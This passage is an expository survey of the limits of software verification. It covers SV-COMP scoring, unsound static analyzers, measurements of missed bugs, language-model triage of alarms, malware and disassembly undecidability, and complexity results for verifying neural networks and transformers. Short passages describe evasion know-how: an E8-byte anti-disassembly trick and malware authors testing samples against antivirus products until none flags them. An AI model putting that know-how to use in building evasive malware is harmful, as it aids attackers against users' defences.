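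Later constructions reduce the number of states to 636 and then 432, but both still await verification. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot determine even S(20). BusyBeaverWiki's monthly report *TMBR* (2026) announces a 372-state machine for Peano arithmetic, a weaker theory of whole numbers, and a 493-state machine for set theory with an extra axiom.

The five-state result covers programs with at most ten instructions, each run on a single input. Ordinary programs are far larger, so they can contain problems as hard as Antihydra, though how often they do is a separate question. Programmers usually have some reason to believe that their loops end, whereas nobody designed the machines on the Busy Beaver list. The 96.69% of those machines that a loop detector settled is therefore not an estimate of how many real programs would be easy to decide.

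### Verification competitions

Nobody can check every C program of a useful size, so researchers compare tools on a shared collection. The largest such comparison is the annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* that the 2026 competition ran 61 tools on 36,402 C tasks and 11 tools on 1,731 Java tasks.

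Each task combines a program with a property and the expected answer. The properties for C include safe use of memory, no overflow in signed integers, no data races and termination. A tool has 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory to answer "true" or "false", or it can leave the task unsolved. It scores as follows:

| Answer | The property holds | The property fails |
|---|---|---|
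| "True" | +2 | −32 |
| "False" | −16 | +1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

A wrong proof cancels the points from 16 correct ones, and a false alarm cancels those from 16 correctly reported errors. Giving either answer therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the answer has more than a 16/17 chance of being right, or about 94%. This scoring discourages guessing but does not exclude tools that are sometimes wrong, so a competing tool may not strictly be a partial decider.

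For many tasks, the tool must also supply a witness, which is evidence for its answer, and it earns points only if a separate program, called a checker, confirms the witness. A witness for an error helps the checker find the failing run, and a witness for a proof may give conditions that hold in every round of a loop. In 2026 the organisers cut the checkers' time limit for proofs from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task is to solve. The competition does not yet support witnesses for some kinds of task, including proofs of memory safety, so there a "true" answer earns points if it matches the expected one.

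Termination tasks are the closest to the Busy Beaver problem, except that the program must stop on every input. To prove termination, a tool can look for a whole number that falls in every round of a loop and never drops below zero. To prove that a program may run forever, it can look for a reachable set of states that a run can stay in forever, much like the closed sets for Turing machines. The Termination Competition, a separate contest for such tools, also includes tasks on rewriting systems, which are sets of rules for replacing one expression with another. AProVE, a tool from RWTH Aachen, has competed in both competitions.

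No tool won every category in the SV-COMP (2026) results. CPAchecker won the category for checking whether a program can reach a given error, ahead of ESBMC-kind and Symbiotic. Symbiotic won the memory safety category, ahead of CPAchecker and UAutomizer. A combination of tools with different strengths can solve tasks that its best member cannot.

The competition calls such a combination a meta verifier if each of its answers could have come from a single component. Meta verifiers run on the same tasks but are not ranked, so one cannot tell from the official winners whether a combination beats the best single tool. Some ranked tools also combine several methods internally, so the line between a tool and a combination is partly a convention.

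Combining tools also has drawbacks. If five tools split 15 minutes equally, each gets three minutes, so a task that takes the fastest of them ten minutes stays unsolved. A program that picks one tool for each task avoids this, but it may pick badly. Wrong answers also accumulate. Suppose a new member gives correct proofs for 15 tasks that the others left open and a wrong proof for one other task. It gains 30 points and loses 32. The proof of S(5) could use many methods without this risk because Coq had checked each of them. In ordinary verification, a combination can reduce the risk by accepting an answer only if an independent checker confirms its witness.

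The organisers first divide the points in each category by its number of tasks, so that large categories do not dominate. As a result, the scores do not show what share of tasks a tool solved. Suppose one category has 100 tasks, another has 900, and the right answer is always "true". A tool that solves all of the first and none of the second gets half the maximum score by solving a tenth of the tasks.

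A high share on these tasks would still be weak evidence about other programs. The organisers need an expected answer for every task, which favours programs that people already understand. The tasks are also public, and teams can run their tools on them and correct mistakes before the final evaluation. The collection includes real software, such as Linux device drivers and 836 tasks from an Intel security module, but it is not a random sample of the programs in use. Someone with a million-line program can use the rankings to choose which tools to try first, but has to run them on that program to learn how much they can settle.

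## Running bug finders that give no guarantee, and measuring them

Astrée can guarantee that it misses no run-time errors partly because flight-control programmers avoid the language features that are hardest to analyze. Ordinary software uses these features heavily. Most analyzers in everyday use give no guarantee. They can miss errors of the kind they look for and also raise false alarms. Users need measurements to know how much to trust a warning from such a tool, or the lack of one.

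### What practical analyzers skip

Through reflection, a Java program can build a method's name while it runs, perhaps from a settings file, and then call that method. An analyzer that has only the source code often cannot determine which method will run. A sound analyzer has to assume that any suitable method in the program could run and change any data it can reach. After one such call, the analyzer can rule out very little and raises alarms nearly everywhere. Many Java analyzers instead treat the call as if it did nothing, or handle it only if the name appears in the code. An analyzer that ignores the call will miss the error if the method closes a file that the program later uses.

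Java programs also call native code, meaning libraries in languages such as C that a Java analyzer cannot read. Long chains of calls take a lot of computation to analyze. If each of ten functions in a chain has four paths, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Many tools therefore follow calls only to a fixed depth, or give up on a function after a time limit.

In the manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), a group of program-analysis researchers defended this practice. They observed that every practical whole-program analysis tool that claims to be precise and scalable is unsound somewhere, and that most researchers outside a small circle of experts do not realise it. They proposed the word "soundy" for an analysis that treats most of a language soundly but deliberately leaves out a few difficult features, and they asked researchers to name those features. A user with that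 list can at least check whether a program uses one of them, such as reflection. Smaragdakis, who co-wrote the manifesto, later added that an analysis proved sound for a simplified version of a language is typically unsound for the full language.

### Reporting only errors that can happen

A tool that misses some errors could still make sure that the errors it reports are real. Peter O'Hearn, who helped build the analyzer Infer, published incorrectness logic for this purpose in 2020.

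A statement in Hoare logic must cover every result the code can produce, and it may also cover results that never occur. In incorrectness logic, a statement may leave out possible results, but every result it describes must be one the code can produce.

Suppose x is a whole number from 0 to 100 and a program sets y to 2x. Hoare logic allows the conclusion that y lies in [0, 200]. Incorrectness logic does not, because that range includes values y never takes, such as 7. It does allow "y is an even number from 0 to 200" and "y is 10". If the program would crash if y were 7, an analyzer that uses intervals raises a false alarm, while one that follows incorrectness logic cannot. If the program crashes when y is 10, the incorrectness-logic analyzer will report the crash as long as it has not dropped that value.

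Such an analyzer can save time by ignoring some paths or following a loop for only a few rounds, and its reports remain true. A sound analyzer instead has to save time by adding values that may not occur, as widening does.

Some functions crash only if a caller passes them a null pointer, one that points to no memory, and perhaps no caller does. Pulse-X, an experimental analyzer built on incorrectness logic, reports an error in a function only if the error can occur whatever the caller does. Its developers said in 2022 that it had found 15 new bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and that the maintainers had fixed them. The guarantee depends on correct descriptions of the language and of any library code the tool does not analyze.

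### How Infer, Coverity and CodeQL look for errors

Infer came from a start-up that Facebook bought in 2013, and Facebook made it open source in 2015. It analyzes one function at a time and writes a summary of what the function requires and what can be true when it returns. The summaries use separation logic, an extension of Hoare logic in which a statement about one part of memory stays valid whatever happens to the other parts. If a function needs something that Infer cannot establish, such as a pointer to valid memory, Infer adds a guessed assumption to the requirements on callers. In OpenSSL, it found code that used a function's result without checking whether it was null. The null value came from several calls further down, and the full explanation of the error had 61 steps. Infer can reuse summaries, so it need not reanalyze the whole program after each change.

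Coverity, a commercial tool that grew out of research at Stanford University, follows paths through the code and tracks the state of each value. If a path releases a piece of memory and then uses it, Coverity raises an alarm. It also infers rules from programmers' habits, so if nearly every call to some function checks the result, the few calls without a check look suspicious. Such guesses can raise false alarms and miss real bugs. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2019), a summary of an article by Coverity's makers, reports that much of the difficulty comes before any analysis. Companies use so many different build tools that even finding all the code is hard. Coverity finds it by intercepting requests to the operating system during a build, but parsing the code is also difficult.

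CodeQL, from GitHub, turns a program into a database that users can search. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) describes this database as holding the program's syntax, the order in which statements can run, and the flow of data between them. A typical security query looks for paths along which data from an outsider reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database command. In one of the paper's examples, a program makes a list of three items: "safe", a value from the user, and "moresafe". It removes the first item, takes the second of the two that remain, which is always "moresafe", and puts it into a database command. CodeQL raises a false alarm because it finds that the user's value went into the list and that something from the list reached the command.

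### What developers do with the warnings

Google judges its analyzers by how developers respond to warnings. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning after which the developer takes no positive action. This includes correct warnings that the developer does not understand, but not mistaken warnings that prompt the developer to tidy up the code.

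At Google, a check that stops a program from compiling must produce no effective false positives. A check that comments during code review, before a change enters the shared code, must keep its effective false positives under 10%. Sadowski admits that she first chose this number "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to suit developers and is close to the limit at other companies. The limit also affects which analyses Google runs. In 2018 most were simple, and none in general use on its two billion lines of code followed data through the whole program.

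An earlier experiment shows why Google did not just count correct warnings. In May 2009, hundreds of its engineers spent a week on warnings from FindBugs, an analyzer for Java. They reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746 of them, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those they reviewed. Many of the rest described real bugs that were not important enough to fix.

Facebook had a similar experience with Infer. At first, Infer ran every night on the whole Android app, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of its findings to the developers most likely to be able to fix them. Developers fixed almost none of them, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the alarms were false. The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the reported issues. The analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed. Developers explained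 that a report about old code interrupts their current work and may concern code they don't know. A fix rate is therefore poor evidence of an analyzer's accuracy unless one also knows how the reports reached developers.

Facebook also counted the errors that Zoncolan, its security analyzer, missed. These were vulnerabilities of the types Zoncolan covers that people had found in other ways, such as security reviews or reports from outside researchers. After more than two years, the count was about 11. This is a minimum, since it excludes vulnerabilities that nobody has found.

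### Four ways to measure missed errors

A person can check whether an alarm is false, but measuring how many errors a tool misses requires a set of errors to look for, and nobody has a complete list of the errors in a large program. Many researchers do not try to measure misses. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, counted 182 papers that show only that a tool detects some vulnerabilities. Just 43 report precision, the share of alarms that are real, and 39 report recall, the share of real errors that the tool reports.

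| Where the errors come from | What the result can show | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs that developers found and fixed | The share of all kinds of bugs that a tool would have caught | Tests and analyzers may already have removed the easy ones |
| Bugs that researchers inject or write on purpose | An exact score, since the list is complete | The bugs may be simpler than real ones |
| Historical vulnerabilities | Misses among errors that mattered for security | An alarm in the right file may be about something else |
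| Security tests on running programs | Whether the program misbehaves, whatever the analyzer reports | Tests cover only the attacks that their authors thought of |

Andrew Habib and Michael Pradel used the first method in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018). They ran the analyzers Infer, Error Prone and SpotBugs on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects. Together the tools found 27, or 4.5%. That is a share of all the bugs, and many of the missed ones were specific to one program, such as a wrong formula, which no general rule describes.

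In 2022, Stephan Lipp, Sebastian Banescu and Alexander Pretschner tested static analyzers on 192 historical vulnerabilities in 27 C programs. Individual analyzers missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities, depending on how strictly the researchers matched alarms to them. Combining analyzers lowered this to between 30% and 69%, but increased the share of flagged functions by about 15 percentage points.

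Newer studies of this kind have found little improvement. In *QLCoder* (2025), CodeQL's standard queries detected 20% of 130 known vulnerabilities, and two other analyzers, Snyk and SpotBugs, detected fewer.

Security tests produce an even lower figure. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested analyzers on programs written by language models. On one set of tasks, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs failed at least one security test, but the analyzers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6%. On another set, the analyzers caught 80.0% to 93.8% of the insecure programs, but the researchers had picked those tasks because analyzers flag their solutions. The high figure therefore reflects the choice of tasks more than the quality of the tools.

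Artificial test cases can mislead in the same way. Iranmanesh and colleagues asked language models to sort CodeQL's alarms into real and false ones on the OWASP Java Benchmark, a collection of small test programs, and on seven real projects. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, and report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.910 on the benchmark but 0.372 on the real projects. Other models did well on both, so a user could not have relied on the benchmark to choose a model.

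### Alarms that do not distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code

The largest recent measurement also raises doubts about how researchers score these tools. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) collected 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. They ran three releases each of CodeQL and Infer, and one version of Semgrep, which mainly matches patterns in the source text. They counted a tool as predicting that code was vulnerable if it raised at least one relevant alarm in the files that the security fix had changed.

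F1 ranged from 0.066 for the oldest Infer release to 0.478 for Semgrep. These scores are less informative than they look, because a tool that raises an alarm on every case would have a higher F1 than all seven. Half of the cases are vulnerable, so that tool would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.67. Newer CodeQL releases had more than twice the F1 of the oldest, but mostly because they raised more alarms on both vulnerable and fixed code.

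Tang and colleagues therefore also calculated the chance that a random vulnerable case has more alarms than a random fixed one, counting ties as half. A tool whose alarms carry no information would score 0.5. All seven results were between 0.495 and 0.526.

This happened with HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic. The 2024 release of CodeQL warned about a possible overflow in a vulnerable file. The warning was unrelated to the vulnerability but counted as a success. The fix left the flagged line unchanged and made HAProxy reject a certain kind of malformed request. CodeQL gave the same warning on the fixed file, where it counted as a false alarm.

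Tang and colleagues traced the largest year-to-year drops in score by hand and found that this was common among them. In those cases, only 6 of 39 CodeQL findings and 2 of 620 Infer findings touched a line that the fix had changed. These were extreme cases, so the shares may not hold for the whole collection. A warning unrelated to the fix may also point to a different real bug, which the study would count as a false alarm on the fixed version. The result suggests that the number of alarms is a poor way to tell vulnerable code from repaired code, but it does not establish that nearly all of the alarms are wrong.

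Some tools also failed without reporting it. All of the Semgrep runs reported success, but the logs of 79% contained parsing errors or timeouts. Infer sometimes captured no code, and the run still counted as a success with no findings. A user who sees "no issues found" should first check how much of the program the tool analyzed.

### Using language models to sort alarms

Examining alarms by hand is slow, so companies have begun to use language models for it. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this at the Chinese technology company Tencent in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*. They took 433 alarms that Tencent's own analyzer had raised on its advertising software, concerning null pointers, access outside an array, or division by zero. Developers and reviewers had already judged 105 of them to be real bugs and 328 (76%) to be false alarms. The share of false alarms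 was above 90% before the researchers discarded records with missing code or unclear verdicts. Examining each alarm by hand took 10 to 20 minutes.

Simply asking a model whether an alarm was real gave correct answers only 40% to 55% of the time. The best method, LLM4PFA, first uses static analysis to collect the conditions that must hold along the path to the suspected error. The model then works out whether these conditions can all hold at once, looking up other code where necessary.

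| Model used with LLM4PFA | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept | Real bugs lost, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 75% | about 26 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 79% | about 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 86% | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 88% | about 13 |

With Claude Opus 4, reviewers would have examined about 112 alarms instead of 433, saving 50 to 110 hours of work but missing about 13 real bugs. None of the models reached the 90% that Du and colleagues say companies expect, and Du and colleagues recommend using the method to replace only one of Tencent's two rounds of review. All four models came out in 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better. Filtering alarms cannot recover bugs that the analyzer missed, and the study did not count those.

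Accuracy alone would have been a misleading measure here. LineVul, an older system that uses a neural network trained to spot vulnerable code, classified every alarm as false, so it was 76% accurate but found no bugs.

Results on open-source software look similar. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), programming agents identified up to 93.3% of CodeQL's false alarms on real Java projects, but the settings that removed the most false alarms could also suppress real vulnerabilities. The filter described in *QASecClaw* (2026) keeps every alarm in a batch if the call to the model fails, times out or returns an answer in the wrong format. If it discarded them instead, a network fault would cause it to miss any real errors in the batch.

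### What happens when the analyzer is wrong

In these systems, a language model relies on an analyzer that may be mistaken. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured how models react to such mistakes. They took pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and asked models to judge each function separately. Each function came with notes in the style of an analyzer, for example that line 12 checks an index before the program uses it. For the same code and model, they varied only the notes. Some notes were true, while others were false assurances that a vulnerable function contained the missing check or false alarms that a repaired function lacked one. Reading the function was enough to refute the false notes.

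True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points in the two models tested on this. DeepSeek's chat model recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when it had true notes about the relevant operations, but only 64% when the notes falsely claimed that the check was there. Of seven models added later to test the finding, four lost between 13 and 19 points.

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations. They raised the DeepSeek chat model's accuracy from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

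When Liu and Gao asked the model in a separate request to check each note against the code, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It also rejected 45% of the true warnings, which may help explain why filters such as Tencent's lose real bugs.

They then gave the model the results of this separate check before it judged the function. On 300 new pairs, its success under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. A second model, Qwen-plus, gained only 6 points, which could be chance. Rewording the notes as claims to verify had at first raised success by 18 points, but on new functions the gain shrank to 8 points and was no longer significant.

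Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, and a real analyzer's mistakes may be harder or easier to detect. Still, the result suggests that anyone who passes an analyzer's findings to a language model should be most careful with statements that something is safe. These are also the statements for which an unsound analyzer provides the least support.

### Detecting malware

Malware detection is undecidable in general, yet programs perform it millions of times a day. In the 1980s, Fred Cohen defined a computer virus as a program that can infect others by modifying them to include a copy of itself, and proved that no procedure can recognise every virus without error. His argument is self-referential, like the usual proof for the halting problem. A program can run the detector on its own text and infect others only if the answer is "harmless", which makes either answer wrong.

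David Chess and Steve White went further in 2000, showing that there are viruses that no detector can recognise without also flagging some harmless programs, even if the detector's makers have captured and studied the virus.

Antivirus software detects malware inexactly, by comparing files with known malware, looking for suspicious features, and sometimes running a program in isolation for a short time. In 2018 Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth published EMBER, a collection of data on 1.1 million Windows files, with a simple statistical model as a baseline. The model detected about 98% of the malicious files in the test set when its threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless ones, and about 93% when it was set to flag only 0.1%. Testing laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives regularly report that the leading commercial products stop more than 99% of the threats in their tests.

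Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms when malware is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 files are malicious. A detector that catches 98% of them and flags 1% of harmless files raises about 98 correct alarms and 999 false ones. At the stricter setting it raises about 93 correct alarms and 100 false ones. This is one reason commercial products also keep lists of files known to be harmless.

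The tests can include only malware that somebody has recognised, so a newer version of the collection, EMBER2024, has a separate set of malicious files that antivirus products initially missed. Malware authors can also carry out Cohen's construction by hand, running each new version through the leading products and releasing it only when none of them raises an alarm.

### Separating code from data

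Disassembly translates a program's machine code back into readable instructions. Analysts need it when they have no source code, as is usual with malware. Disassembly is difficult because a file may mix instructions and data, and both are stored as bytes. On the x86 processors in most PCs, instructions also vary in length from 1 to 15 bytes, so decoding from the wrong byte gives different instructions.

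R. Nigel Horspool and Nenad Marovac pointed out in 1980 that telling which bytes of a program are code is an undecidable problem. As with recognising dead code, the difficulty is that the program may reach a byte only after a computation that might never stop.

Compilers, however, produce very regular files. In 2016, Dennis Andriesse and colleagues tested nine disassemblers on 981 compiled programs. The simplest approach, linear sweep, decodes one instruction after another from the first byte. It recovered every instruction in the programs from two common compilers, GCC and Clang, because they kept data out of the code section on x86. Microsoft's compiler places some data between instructions, but the best tools still identified more than 99% of the instructions in its programs correctly. Finding where each function begins was much harder. Even good tools often missed a fifth or more of the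 functions in optimised programs.

These results do not carry over to programs written to prevent disassembly. A simple trick is to jump over a single byte with the value E8, which normally begins a five-byte instruction. The processor skips that byte, but linear sweep reads it and the next four bytes as one instruction, and so misses what those four bytes really contain. A disassembler that follows jumps avoids this mistake. The programmer can then replace the jump with a conditional one whose condition always holds but is hard to evaluate. To know whether the extra byte is code, the disassembler must work out whether the condition can ever fail, and no procedure can do that for every program.

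## Working out how hard a neural network is to verify

Disassembly, dead-code detection and the halting problem are all undecidable because no procedure can tell, for every computation, whether it will stop. A neural network always stops when it processes an input. The input is a list of numbers, which pass through a fixed sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the number of operations in it depends only on the network's design and the length of the input.

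Rice's theorem does not apply to a single forward pass over inputs of limited size, because there are only finitely many such inputs. Running the network on each of them would answer any question about its input-output behaviour.

In practice there are far too many inputs to check one by one. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The important question for networks is therefore how much computation a cleverer method would need.

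### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory a method needs grows with the length of the question. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as n³ for a question of length n.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a filled-in grid proves that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution. NEXP is the same, except that the proof and the time to check it may grow exponentially. EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory, however long it takes.

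A problem is complete for one of these classes if it belongs to the class and a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in the class. Most researchers believe that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time method, but nobody has proved it. NEXP-complete and EXPSPACE-complete problems have been proved to have none.

These worst-case hardness results show that some instances must take a very long time, but a method may still settle most instances people care about in seconds.

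### Counterparts of Rice's theorem for circuits

A Boolean circuit is the simplest computation of fixed size, and deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1 is NP-complete. But some non-trivial semantic properties of circuits are easy to decide. For example, running a circuit once is enough to decide whether it outputs 1 when every input is 0. For ordinary programs, the same kind of question is undecidable because the run might not end.

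A counterpart of Rice's theorem must therefore concern questions about all inputs together. Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan considered properties that depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1, such as "at least one", "exactly 17" or "an odd number". They proved that every non-trivial property of this kind is hard for UP, the class of NP problems in which each "yes" answer has exactly one proof. UP-hardness is weaker than NP-hardness, but a polynomial-time method for deciding any one of these properties could also be used to factor large numbers quickly, which would break widely used encryption.

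Boaz Barak and colleagues discussed a different "scaled-down" version of Rice's theorem in their 2001 paper on whether one can hide how a program works. Rice's theorem suggests that a program's text gives no general advantage over running it. Under the scaled-down version, any semantic property of circuits that is easy to decide from a circuit's design is also easy to decide by running the circuit on chosen inputs.

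They showed that an extended version, in which the method has to be right only about certain circuits, is false if a basic kind of secure encryption exists. Two ordinary programs illustrate the idea. One returns a secret number when given a password, and otherwise returns 0. The other takes the text of a program, runs that program on the password and reports whether it returns the secret. Anyone who has both texts can give the first to the second and get "yes". If the first program always returned 0, the answer would be "no". Someone who can only run the programs would have to guess the password to tell these cases apart. The construction for circuits also needs encryption, because a circuit is too small to take its own full description as input.

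### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether any allowed input leads such a network to a given kind of output is NP-complete. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in both halves of the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output).

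The proof translates logic into arithmetic. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three parts each. Take the conditions "x or y or z" and "not x or not y or z". The network receives x, y and z as numbers from 0 to 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true, and computes this sum:

```
output = ReLU(1 − x − y − z)
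       + ReLU(x + y − z − 1)
       + ½ − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x)
       + the same line for y, and again for z
```

The first line is 0 if at least one of x, y and z is true, and the second is 0 if the second condition holds. The third line is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. Without such lines, setting every input to ½ would appear to satisfy any list of conditions, since three halves add up to more than 1. No line can be negative, so the output is 0 if and only if the inputs are true or false values that satisfy both conditions. A method that could quickly determine whether any given network can output 0 could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

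The problem is also in NP, even though a network that takes real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs. Each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving 0. Fixing which neurons are on makes the network a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether that function can reach the output in question. If it can, the list of neurons that are on is a short proof that the output is reachable. But a network with 1,000 such neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, or about 10³⁰¹.

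One bad input is enough to show that a network can go wrong, but nobody knows of an equally short kind of proof that a network never goes wrong. Similarly, it is easier to confirm that a program can crash than that it never crashes.

The construction above needs several neurons for every variable, but verification can be hard even with few neurons per layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer but is NP-complete with four, even if the input is a single number between 0 and 1, provided the network may have many layers. The cases of two and three neurons are open for such inputs. Estimating the network's lowest output to within a certain constant is also NP-hard.

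### Storing a tape in a number

A network with four neurons per layer can handle long lists of variables because one number can encode many symbols. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used this kind of encoding in 1991 to show that recurrent networks, which feed their output back in as input, can simulate any Turing machine.

The tape can be written as a base 4 fraction, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64, or 31/64. This avoids two problems with binary fractions. In binary, 0.0111… and 0.1000… are equal, so two different tapes would give the same number. Reading the first binary digit would also require a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, and a ReLU network can compute only continuous functions.

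If the first symbol is 0, the number lies between ¼ and ½. If it is 1, the number lies between ¾ and 1. The gap leaves room for a continuous function to rise from 0 to 1:

```
first = 4·ReLU(x − ½) − 4·ReLU(x − ¾)
rest  = 4x − 1 − 2·first
```

For x = 31/64, the first line gives 0, which is the first symbol. The second gives 15/16 = 3/4 + 3/16, which encodes the remaining symbols, 1 and 1. The network puts a digit d in front of a tape by computing (x + d)/4.

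Two such numbers describe the whole tape, one for the cells to the left of the head and one for the rest. To move the head right, the network removes the first digit of the right-hand number and puts the symbol the machine writes in front of the left-hand number.

### Running the same network repeatedly

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study networks with four inputs, four outputs and four neurons per layer, where each output becomes the next input. For every Turing machine, one of these networks simulates it exactly. The first of the four numbers holds the left part of the tape, the second holds the machine's state and the right part of the tape, the third is working space, and the fourth is an error flag.

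The flag deals with starting points that do not encode a tape. A verification question covers a whole region of inputs, and most points in the region are invalid. For x = 0.6, the reading function gives 0.4, which is neither symbol. From an invalid point, the network might reach a forbidden state that the Turing machine never reaches. A continuous function that maps every point of a region to a valid tape must map them all to the same tape, so the network only detects invalid digits. When it is about to read one, the flag rises above 0 and stays above 0, and the verification question is restricted to runs in which the flag is 0.

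Bournez and colleagues then ask whether any starting point in one region ever leads to a second region. The difficulty depends on the limit on repetitions and the notation used to write it. In unary notation, where each mark counts as one, a limit of a million takes a million marks. In binary it takes 20 digits, so a short question can allow an enormous number of repetitions.

| Limit on repetitions | Difficulty | Reason |
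|---|---|---|
| Written in unary | NP-complete | A suitable starting point is a short proof, and following it to the limit takes polynomial time |
| Written in binary | NEXP-complete | Following a starting point can take exponentially many repetitions |
| None | Undecidable | The network can simulate any Turing machine, so the question includes the halting problem |

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable even from a single known starting point. With a limit, one could run the network from that point, so the difficulty comes from considering a whole region of starting points.

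The simulation requires exact arithmetic. Each move of the head multiplies a number by 4, which also multiplies any rounding error by 4. A standard 64-bit number can hold only about 26 base-4 digits, so a network on real hardware would soon lose the contents of the tape. Such a network also has finitely many states, so the finite-memory objection to applying Rice's theorem to ordinary computers holds for it too.

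The problem can remain hard even without exact arithmetic. Bournez and colleagues also consider a version that tolerates small errors, for networks with six neurons per layer and any of the common smooth functions in place of ReLU. This version is still NP-complete when the limit is written in unary. They caution that their worst-case results do not by themselves explain how verifiers perform on trained networks. They believe that bounded questions become easier for networks that never enlarge the difference between two states.

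### Transformers and texts of any length

Current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and an attention layer updates each list using a weighted average of the lists at other positions. The weights depend on scores for how well two positions match. Softmax attention, the usual kind, gives every position some weight and gives more to those with higher scores. Hard attention, which is easier to analyze, uses only the positions with the highest score.

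A verifier might check whether any text makes a spam filter output "not spam". Each forward pass stops, but there are infinitely many texts if they can have any length.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that it is undecidable whether a transformer accepts at least one text, for transformers that use hard attention and precise information about each token's position. The question remains undecidable if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Their proof uses the problem of covering an unlimited grid with tiles whose edges must match. For any set of tiles, they construct a transformer that accepts a text only if the text describes a correct tiling.

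Limiting the length of the texts makes the question decidable. As with the repeated network, it is then NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary. Sälzer and colleagues also consider quantized transformers, which store every value with a fixed number of bits. The information about positions must then eventually repeat, which has a similar effect to limiting the length. If the transformer uses the repeating position signals common in practice, the problem is in NEXP. With arbitrary signals it is still decidable, but NEXP-hard.

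Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) found in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that verification is even harder for a different kind of transformer. These transformers also work with a fixed number of bits, but each position attends to exactly one other position, such as the best-matching earlier one, with ties going to the latest. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts.

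Verification is hard because a small transformer can check a long binary count. Suppose a text begins 0000a#0001b#0010a#, where each block contains a four-digit binary number and a letter. The transformer compares each block with the one before it and rejects the text unless the number has gone up by one. It can also require the count to reach 1111, so every accepted text has 16 blocks. With n-digit numbers, every accepted text has 2ⁿ blocks, but the transformer's size grows only moderately with n.

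If the count then starts again from 0, each round can represent the tape of a Turing machine at one moment, with one block per cell. A position can find the latest earlier block with the same number, which is the same cell one step before, and check that the machine has followed its rules. The transformer can therefore check a run of a machine with 2ⁿ cells. Such a machine can run for so long that even for n = 10 the shortest accepted text has at least 2¹⁰²⁴ tokens, or about 10³⁰⁸.

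No computer could store that text, so we can conclude little from the result about inputs that a real model can receive. The result also depends on the details of attention. If each position attends only backwards, and to the earliest match instead of the latest, the problem is in NEXP. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how far their results on compactness extend to softmax transformers with a fixed number of bits, which are closest to the models in use.

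Verification can be undecidable even for transformers that have no information about the order of the tokens. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Counting Power of Transformers* for softmax transformers with two attention layers. Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to determine whether an equation between polynomials has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no procedure can do this for every equation.

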